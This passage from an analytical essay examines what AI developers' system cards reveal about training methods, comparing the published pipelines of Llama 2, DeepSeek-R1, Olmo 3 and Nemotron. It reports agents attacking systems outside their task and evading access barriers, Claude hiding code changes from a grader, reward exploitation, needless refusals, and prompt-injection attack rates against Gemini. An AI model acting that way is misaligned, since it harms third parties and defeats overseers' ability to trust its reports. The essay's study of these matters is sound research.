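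Someone deciding whether to use the claude.ai app can reasonably rely on the combined score, because they would be using the whole product. The score is a poor guide for a business building on the API, a partner with special access, or a researcher who wants to know whether a training method worked.

Training still matters when a model has classifiers, because they don't catch everything the model gets wrong. Most classifiers cover a few high-risk subjects, and the nearly equal scores of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on general harmful requests show how much depends on the model itself. Monitoring has gaps too. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour runs while Astra works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, and coverage varies between products.

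Safeguards may also be switched off where a model is most likely to cause trouble. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented this, which implies that they weren't active during the test. That supports the case for such safeguards, but without them, only the model's own behaviour could have prevented the break-in.

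OpenAI later built a test that tempts a model to attack infrastructure outside its task. With cybersecurity safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Training has probably helped, but it hasn't solved the problem. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, also reported by OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

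Developers use both kinds of protection partly because each can catch the other's failures. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. The benefit depends on how often they fail together, and separate scores for each layer don't measure that. Refusals and classifiers that each missed 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they always failed on the same requests.

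## Testing the labels on models whose training is published in detail

Nobody outside Anthropic, Google or OpenAI can check those companies' short descriptions of training against the full pipelines. Some other developers publish most of their pipeline, so a reader can summarize it in the kind of sentence a system card would contain and see which facts that sentence leaves out. Five models documented this way, from 2023 to 2026, differ in who judged the answers and what produced the reward.

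### Human comparisons in Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2-Chat fits "RLHF" in the narrow sense better than most later models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, followed by supervised fine-tuning and five rounds of RLHF. For the fine-tuning, Meta started with public instruction data and then collected 27,540 examples through outside vendors, whose annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. For reward modeling, annotators wrote prompts and chose the better of two answers, which produced 1,418,091 comparisons. Meta collected these in weekly batches, using answers from its latest models, to keep the reward accurate as the chat model changed.

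Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. OpenAI's published rewards instead add or multiply two such scores. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe answers scored above that threshold.

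Meta used several kinds of safety data. Annotators wrote a few thousand safe answers to prompts designed to provoke unsafe ones, and later picked the safest of the model's own answers to such prompts. In a step it calls context distillation, Meta also had the model answer risky prompts under an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then fine-tuned it on those answers without the instruction. It kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original, and no person compared the two.

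Even for Llama 2, "RLHF" covers more than one training method. Up to the fourth round, Meta used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring of several answers. It then added reinforcement learning with PPO. The Llama 2 paper classes both as RL algorithms, but Meta's later report on Llama 3 puts rejection sampling under supervised fine-tuning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the sampled answers, so "RLHF" for the smaller models included imitating a larger one.

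### Model judgements in DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, gives four stages after pretraining:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning on a small set.** DeepSeek used thousands of examples of worked reasoning from an earlier model. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.
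2. **Reinforcement learning with automatic checks.** Programs compared answers with known results in mathematics, science and logic, and ran tests on code. An extra reward encouraged the model to reason in one language.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.** About 600,000 were reasoning examples, which DeepSeek sampled from the stage 2 model and filtered for correct answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
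4. **Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps. Scores from two reward models, for helpfulness and safety, counted only in the last 400.

DeepSeek says stage 4 is meant to align the model further with human preferences, but the helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. The safety reward model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. DeepSeek doesn't state whether people or a model applied those labels. Its appendix also conflicts with its main text by describing both reward models as trained on ranked answers.

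DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only 400 steps because it found that longer training could teach the model to exploit errors in those rewards. Stage 4 still changed the model's chat answers considerably, raising its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of which answers a judge prefers, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The last 400 steps probably account for most of the gain in chat, since DeepSeek used general instructions only in those steps.

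Only about 12,000 of the roughly 160,000 RL prompts concerned harmlessness. DeepSeek scored each general prompt for either helpfulness or safety, without a threshold like Meta's that lets a safety score replace the helpfulness score. DeepSeek rates the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better with its risk control system, which people who download the weights don't get.

The Allen Institute for AI published far more about Olmo 3, including its training data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages for the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and an extension to longer texts. The chat and reasoning versions then went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common name for RL with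 automatic checks. The mid-training data deliberately included instructions and reasoning, so the base model had already been trained on both before "post-training" began.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues' study of self-fulfilling misalignment, gives the amounts as 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The researchers reran both stages on their own models, which they could not have done from the information in a system card.

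The term "preference pairs" doesn't imply human preferences here either. For Olmo 2, the previous generation, GPT-4o scored answers from 20 outside models and from Olmo 2 itself. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not harmlessness. The developers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the others. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately built pairs whose answers contrast, including pairs that encourage brevity.

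"RLVR" is too narrow a name for Olmo 3's last stage. Its prompts come from both "verifiable and non-verifiable domains", including general chat. Chat prompts rarely have a known correct answer, so some presumably need another kind of grader.

Olmo 3's stated aims are long-context reasoning, function calling, coding, instruction following, chat and knowledge. Safety isn't among them, and the headline results include no safety test. But because the data is public, a reader can search it for refusals without relying on the developers' summary.

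### "RLHF" in two recipes from 2026

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open post-training recipe with supervised fine-tuning, RL on instruction following, reasoning and coding, and then a stage called RLHF. It defines that stage as "RL against a learned reward model", and the developers collected no new human labels for it. They used an existing reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose creators combined human and AI labelling. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, but the developers didn't use the comparisons and scored the new answers with the reward model instead. They added the stage partly because answers had grown longer without becoming more useful, so the reward also penalised length.

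NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is among the most detailed reports on an open-weight model this year. The abstract summarises post-training as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, "RLVR and RLHF", with specialist teachers and distillation for the larger model, Super. The full pipeline for Super is longer:

1. **More pretraining.** NVIDIA trained an earlier model for another 1 trillion tokens to match the predictions of a larger one. It then added text in Indian languages, long documents and software engineering data.
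2. **Supervised fine-tuning in two rounds.** The data covered images, reasoning, chat, long documents, safety and agentic tasks. Other companies' models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote many of the answers.
3. **Joint reinforcement learning.** NVIDIA mixed RLVR and RLHF, sending each answer to an automatic check or a reward model depending on the task.
4. **Specialist teachers.** NVIDIA trained further versions of the model separately on agentic tasks, reasoning, vision and "alignment".
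5. **Distillation.** The model from step 3 learned from these teachers in two rounds.

NVIDIA trained the "alignment" teacher mainly through RLHF. The reward came from a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to assess answers in text. This model compared each answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 and scored it on several rubrics, and NVIDIA used the average score as the reward. The reward model therefore combines features of a learned reward model and a language model prompted with a rubric. NVIDIA mentions newly collected preference data but doesn't say who supplied the preferences.

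The name "alignment" is misleading for this teacher if readers take the word to mean safety. NVIDIA wanted to improve chat and match human preferences more closely, and the data also covered the model's identity and its tendency to mix languages.

In the distillation step, the model being trained, called the student, writes an answer and the teacher for that subject rates every token:

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

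The teacher and the student give token $y_t$ the probabilities $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ after the preceding text $c_t$. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the result is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.02, the result is −2.3 and training makes it less likely. No reward model or automatic check scores the answer. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, so some of the effect of RLHF reached the released model through another model's probabilities.

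NVIDIA covers Super's safety data in one sentence. It mostly reused the data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with additions on demographic bias and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that this data has about 45,000 examples in English and a total of about 135,000 with translations into six languages. A model wrote each answer under a response policy chosen for the prompt and included reasoning about safety guidelines. This resembles the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. Ultra's RL stage also included safety and chat tasks, all labeled RLVR. A reader who looked for safety training under "RLHF" would therefore miss the best-documented part of that training.

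NVIDIA's other 2026 reports use "RLHF" for other training setups. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after RLVR and RL on software engineering. The RLHF data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines human preferences with synthetic safety data. NVIDIA reused Ultra's reward model for the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026).

### One sentence for each pipeline

This table shows what each developer might have written if it had published only one sentence about training after pretraining. The sentences are invented. They use the developers' own terms but leave out judges, graders and amounts, as many system cards do.

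| Model | One-sentence description |
|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | "We used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to align the model with human preferences for helpfulness and safety." |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "We used supervised fine-tuning and RL to improve reasoning and align the model with human preferences." |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | "We used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR." |
| Rufus-Air | "We used supervised fine-tuning and several stages of RL, including RLHF." |
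| Nemotron 3.5 Super | "We used supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and RLHF." |

The next table shows which of the five questions each sentence still answers. "Misleading" means a literal reader would probably get a wrong answer.

| Model | Who judged? | What produced the reward? | What data? | Which stage? | What lies outside the model? | A different pipeline that fits the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
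| Llama 2-Chat | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | One reward model for both aims, and PPO in every round |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Misleading | No | No | Partly | No | Llama 2's pipeline with added training in mathematics |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | The same stages, with people choosing between the answers |
| Rufus-Air | Misleading | Partly | No | Partly | No | The same stages, with newly hired raters |
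| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Nemotron 3 Super's pipeline, with RLHF as a separate stage |

The labels preserve information about training stages best, because most of them are names of stages. Even so, the sentence for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show that fine-tuning and RL alternated, and the one for Nemotron 3.5 Super omits the distillation that came after both. Information about who or what did the judging is the least well preserved. "RLHF" correctly implies human judges for Llama 2 but wrongly implies new human judgements for Rufus-Air, and readers can't tell the two cases apart from the sentences.

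The vaguer sentence "The model underwent post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning" is true of all five models, but it is still more specific than Anthropic's recent wording for Claude.

Real descriptions of training can be as close to each other as the invented ones. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) relays two developers' accounts of their models in almost identical words. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and one other method "to align with human preferences for helpfulness and safety". The other method is RLHF for Meta's Llama 3 and DPO for the second model. That difference is weak evidence that the models were trained differently, because Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 names RLHF where its technical report describes DPO.

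A developer could restore much of the lost information with little extra text. For DeepSeek-R1, one more sentence would be enough: "Another model scored helpfulness, a reward model trained on safe and unsafe examples scored safety, and both scores were used only in the last 400 RL steps." This would not give competitors any data, prompts or code.

### Limits of the comparison

These pipelines show what a label can leave out, but they are weak evidence of what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI do. Open developers often train on answers from other companies' models, as NVIDIA did. A company with one of the strongest models has less to gain from doing this, and it may have more money for expert raters and more data from its own users. The balance between human and AI judgement could therefore be quite different in the training of closed models.

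Even detailed reports omit some facts, such as who labelled DeepSeek's safety data and who supplied NVIDIA's new preferences. The Nemotron 3.5 Super report refers readers to the Ultra report for its safety data, and the Ultra report attributes the English examples to Nemotron 3 Super.

Safety also gets less attention than capabilities. Ultra has 135,000 safety examples, compared with about 3.5 million for competitive programming and 3.7 million for mathematics, not counting proofs. Counts don't measure influence, but NVIDIA's main results for Nemotron 3.5 Super also include no test of responses to harmful requests or of needless refusals. Readers therefore can't use those results to judge whether the safety data worked.

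Even a fully published training recipe doesn't show what each part contributed. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that most published recipes use a mixture of datasets, so their results show only the effect of the whole mixture. Its researchers trained the model on five datasets one at a time. When they used only software engineering tasks, the model's score on the coding test SWE-bench Pro V2 rose from 86.9% to 92.1%.

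Meta ran a similar test on safety data for Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores improved and average helpfulness stayed level, but the model refused harmless requests more often, especially ones that sounded dangerous. The safety and helpfulness scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they could contain the same errors as the reward models used to train Llama 2-Chat.

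## Deciding which research methods a disclosure shows to be in use

Researchers who study a training method often want to know whether leading developers use it. Someone who studies the failures of reward models, for example, needs to know whether Anthropic or OpenAI still uses one in training. A single sentence in a developer's disclosure can describe several different training pipelines, so researchers can usually only estimate how likely it is that the developer uses the method, and the estimate depends on how much the developer has disclosed.

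### Four grades of evidence

It helps to grade the evidence separately for each method and each model. The table runs from the weakest grade to the strongest.

| Grade | What the developer has published | Example | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | The name of a method | "Safe-completions" in the GPT-5 system card | OpenAI gave GPT-5 some training that it calls by this name |
| Described | An account of how the method works, with no link to this model | The 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, as evidence about Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic knows how to use the method and may have done so |
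| Applied | A statement that the method, as described, trained this model | Human comparisons and a rubric grader for Gemini 2.5 | Both contributed to the reward, in unknown proportions |
| Measured | A result that the developer credits to the method | Training against prompt injection for Gemini 2.5 | The training probably made such attacks less successful |

A disclosure may **name** a method without explaining how it works. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI writes that all the GPT-5 models feature "safe-completions", its latest safety-training approach, to prevent disallowed content. The sentence doesn't describe the judge, reward or data. Readers can find out more because Yuan and colleagues published the method and linked it to GPT-5. Two documents can be combined this way when they use the same name for the method and apply it to the same model.

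Evidence in the "described" category usually comes from a research paper and weakens with age. It is stronger if the developer later used the method in several released models.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 states that human preferences and a rubric grader both contributed to the reward. This shows that both were applied in training Gemini 2.5, but not whether its successors use them. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro names "human and critic feedback" without explaining it, so a reader can only assume that the critics still work the same way.

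Google tested Gemini with emails containing hidden instructions to send the user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. Google used three automated methods to write the instructions. The table shows how often the best attack from each method obtained the information.

| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic (rewrites the message to be more persuasive) | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% |
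| Beam Search (adds random tokens) | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% |
| TAP (tries scenarios such as role-play) | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% |

Google credits the improvement in Gemini 2.5 to adversarial training, or training the model on attacks of this kind. It added this training only in the 2.5 models, but two of the three rates had already fallen in Gemini 2.0 Flash, so other changes probably explain part of the total drop since Gemini 1.5.

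A developer can also report the effect of a method that it barely describes. OpenAI credits "robustness training" for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks and implies that attacker models supplied prompts for that training, but doesn't explain how Astra learned from them. The result is evidence that some training worked, but a researcher can't tell which method to study.

### Misleading names and misleading silence

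A developer that names a method in a disclosure does not necessarily use it. In the Gemini 2.5 report, for example, Google uses the phrase "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI" only for supervised fine-tuning, to describe how it produced better answers to prompts on which Gemini had broken a policy or refused needlessly.

The method disclosed for Gemini 2.5 resembles, at most, the critique-and-revision half of Constitutional AI. People rather than a model made the comparisons for Gemini's reward model, so a reader who noted "Gemini 2.5 uses Constitutional AI" would probably be wrong about who made the comparisons.

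The word "constitution" can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document "a crucial part of our model training process", but that doesn't show how Anthropic uses it in training. The constitution also may not cover every Claude model, because the document itself, *Claude’s Constitution*, is for mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

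The other error is to conclude that a developer doesn't use a method because no card names it. In the training paragraph on page 11 of the Claude Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic mentions only "post-training and fine-tuning". But the table of contents lists a review of training data, starting on page 97, with sections titled "Verbalized grader awareness" and "Reward hacking and lying in RL environments". Those titles are good evidence that Anthropic used reinforcement learning with graders.

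OpenAI's cards provide a similar case. In December 2025, OpenAI listed three sources of training data for GPT-5.2: public information on the internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Nine months later, the equivalent sentence for Astra mentions only "diverse datasets". OpenAI evidently shortened the sentence, since it also omits the internet and partners, which OpenAI lists as sources for Astra in the summary it filed under EU rules. The omission of human trainers therefore doesn't show that they no longer contribute.

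A developer can disclose less even when nothing suggests its training has changed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A reader comparing that card with earlier ones might wrongly conclude from the missing details that the problem had gone away.

### A calculation with invented numbers

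Bayes' rule shows how much a term in a card should change a reader's belief about which methods are in use. The inputs below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% estimate that a developer uses rubric graders for safety, then sees "RLHF" in its system card. Suppose also that the term appears in 60% of cards from developers with such graders and in 80% of cards from developers without them. The new estimate is:

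$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.18}{0.74} \approx 24\%$$

A reader who takes "RLHF" more literally assumes that 5% of developers with rubric graders would call their method RLHF, instead of 60%. The table shows both calculations for 100 imaginary developers.

| | All developers | Write "RLHF", at 60% | Write "RLHF", at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rubric graders | 30 | 18 | 1.5 |
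| Without rubric graders | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Share with rubric graders | 30% | 24% | 3% |

Both readers saw the same card and started from the same estimate. They differ only in their assumption about how companies use "RLHF". The known cases count against the literal reader's assumption. Google told the Transparency Index that it used RLHF on Gemini 2.5, whose reward included a rubric grader. OpenAI used the term "RLHF fine-tuning" for GPT-4, which also had a rubric grader. These two cases suggest that 5% is much too low, though they don't show that the true figure is 60%.

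The literal reader's mistake also affects how they interpret later evidence. Suppose both readers then find a passage that is 20 times as likely to come from a developer with rubric graders as from one without them, and that this clue is independent of the first. The estimate of 24% rises to 87%, but the estimate of 3% rises only to 35%, so the literal reader would still think the developer probably doesn't use rubric graders.

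The same method shows how much the estimate should change when a card doesn't mention rubric graders. If only a fifth of developers with rubric graders mentioned them in their cards, and no other developers did, an omission would lower the estimate from 30% to 26%. If nine-tenths mentioned them, it would lower the estimate to 4%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because recent cards contain so little about training.

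### Which problems with RLHF still apply

A mistake about the method can misdirect research. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) groups the known problems with RLHF by whether they involve the human feedback, the reward model or the policy (the model being trained). It uses "RLHF" in the narrow sense, for methods that combine all three.

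Casper and colleagues also classed each problem as tractable or fundamental. Developers could solve a tractable problem with better RLHF, but fully overcoming a fundamental one would require a method other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not strict.

The first two columns of the table summarise some of their problems. The other two columns are inferences about what happens when a model replaces the human judges, and when a prompted model with a rubric replaces both the judges and the reward model.

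| Problem | Type | AI judge with a fitted reward model | Prompted model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges make careless mistakes | Tractable | Less tiredness, but more systematic errors | Less tiredness, but more systematic errors |
| Judges can't evaluate difficult work well | Fundamental | Remains, unless the AI judge is better at the task than people | Remains, though an expert's rubric can help |
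| Judges can be misled | Fundamental | Remains | Remains |
| Comparisons don't show how much better an answer is | Fundamental | Mostly remains | Avoidable, because the grader can give scores |
| One reward can't represent people who disagree | Fundamental | Remains | Remains, and the rubric's authors decide whose view counts |
| A reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels | Fundamental | Remains | No reward model to fit, but the grader can misread the rubric |
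| Training exploits errors in the reward | Fundamental | Remains | Remains |
| The trained model behaves badly in new situations | Fundamental | Remains | Remains |
| RL reduces the variety of answers | Tractable | Remains | Remains |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with comparisons through an example with two types of action. The judge always values type A at 1. Type B is worth 10, but the judge notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of direct comparisons, and a reward model would learn to favour it. If the judge gave these values as scores instead, B would average 4 and A would average 1, so training would favour B. Scoring helps only if the scores are well calibrated, and Casper and colleagues note that people's scores often aren't.

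Changing the judge does little to solve the policy's problems, because they come mainly from reinforcement learning or pretraining. Leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't remove all of them. For example, text-davinci-002 gave narrow outputs even though OpenAI trained it without reinforcement learning.

AI judges add further problems. In three experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. A developer that relies on an AI judge to align a model must also first make sure that the judge is aligned.

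Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that the fundamental problems remain when automated graders replace human ones. Casper and colleagues warned that models could learn to mislead human judges, and models have since misled automated ones. For example, Claude hid code changes from a grader during training. When Anthropic later asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise the work from records of those sessions, it mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, so Claude seems to have hidden them mainly to pass the grader.

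Rubrics also favor long answers, which have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI corrects for this in HealthBench Professional, a test that grades answers to clinicians against rubrics, by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5, whose answers were longer, lost 5.4 points. A developer that used such a rubric as a reward without a correction would be training its model to write long answers.

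How well training carries over to new situations is also an open problem. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. After that training was complete, OpenAI built a test in which a model hits a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, while doing office work. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the penalties explain Astra's lower rate, their effect carried over only partly.

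How much a researcher needs to know about a developer's method depends on the research question. Findings about how to select and instruct raters would apply to the reward model for Gemini 2.5, but not to its rubric grader. Findings about how models exploit errors in a reward would apply to almost any pipeline with reinforcement learning, so a researcher who studies them can work from a much vaguer disclosure.

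### A completed record for GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra card is a good worked example because its evidence is spread over many sections. Newer cards exist, including one for the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out on November 9. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that card, covers its training section under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary", which suggests it contains little new.

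The record below uses the Astra card as it stood after OpenAI revised it on September 29, 2026.

| Question | Answer | Where the evidence is | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the answers? | Unknown | No passage identifies the judges used in training | None |
| What produced the reward? | Graders of an unknown type, which penalise cheating and unauthorised actions | Alignment | Applied |
| What data did the developer use? | Varied examples that apply the Model Spec, and prompts from attacker models, in an unknown format | Alignment; robustness | Applied |
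| Which stage did the work? | Several, from the mix of pretraining data to reinforcement learning | Safety overview; alignment | Applied |
| Which protections lie outside the model? | Classifiers, monitoring of tool use, limits for users under 18, and a confirmation policy in the agent's instructions | Several sections | Not training |

In the section on monitorability, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant part of the reward came from grading Astra's written reasoning directly. The graders therefore probably scored answers and actions, which matters to anyone studying whether training teaches models to disguise their reasoning.

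The evidence for individual methods varies more than the table suggests. Training against prompt injection reaches the "measured" grade. On OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both the training and the test. Gray Swan, an outside company, estimated that attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of about three. The tests differ in other ways too, but the outside result is the safer guide to how well the training generalises.

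Safe-completion training counts only as "named" in the Astra card, where "Safe Completions" is the heading of a section of test results and "safe completion rate" is a score. Neither shows that OpenAI trained Astra with the reward it developed for GPT-5. Deliberative alignment counts as "described" because the card describes it without naming it. OpenAI probably used some form of both methods.

Rubric graders get no grade because no passage about Astra's training mentions them. Recording them as unused would still be a mistake, since OpenAI used them for earlier models.

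### A disclosure statement of about 100 words

Casper and colleagues proposed a list of facts that companies should disclose about RLHF. It includes how they selected and trained their raters, what type of feedback they collected, how they checked its quality, and how they fitted and tested the reward model. For a rubric grader, the list would need additions such as who wrote the rubric, which model applies it, and how often that model's grades match people's.

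A shorter statement can still answer all five questions. This one is for an imaginary model:

> After pretraining, we fine-tuned the model on example answers that staff and another model wrote under our published behaviour policy. We then used reinforcement learning. Paid raters compared answers for helpfulness, and we trained a reward model on their choices. A language model graded safety against rubrics that our policy team wrote, and people checked a sample of its grades. Unsafe answers scored zero, however helpful they were. Programs checked mathematics and code. The safety prompts covered chats and tool use. Outside the model, classifiers block some requests about weapons and hacking. We measured the safety scores in this card without those classifiers.

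The statement contains no prompts, rubrics, code or supplier names. A competitor would learn that the company pays raters and uses a rubric grader, but Google has already disclosed about as much for Gemini 2.5. Casper and colleagues argue that companies can often describe safety measures without giving details that others could implement, and can show any sensitive details to auditors privately.

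Each training claim in the statement would count as "applied". For a claim to count as "measured", the company would have to add a result, such as the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals with and without the rubric grader.
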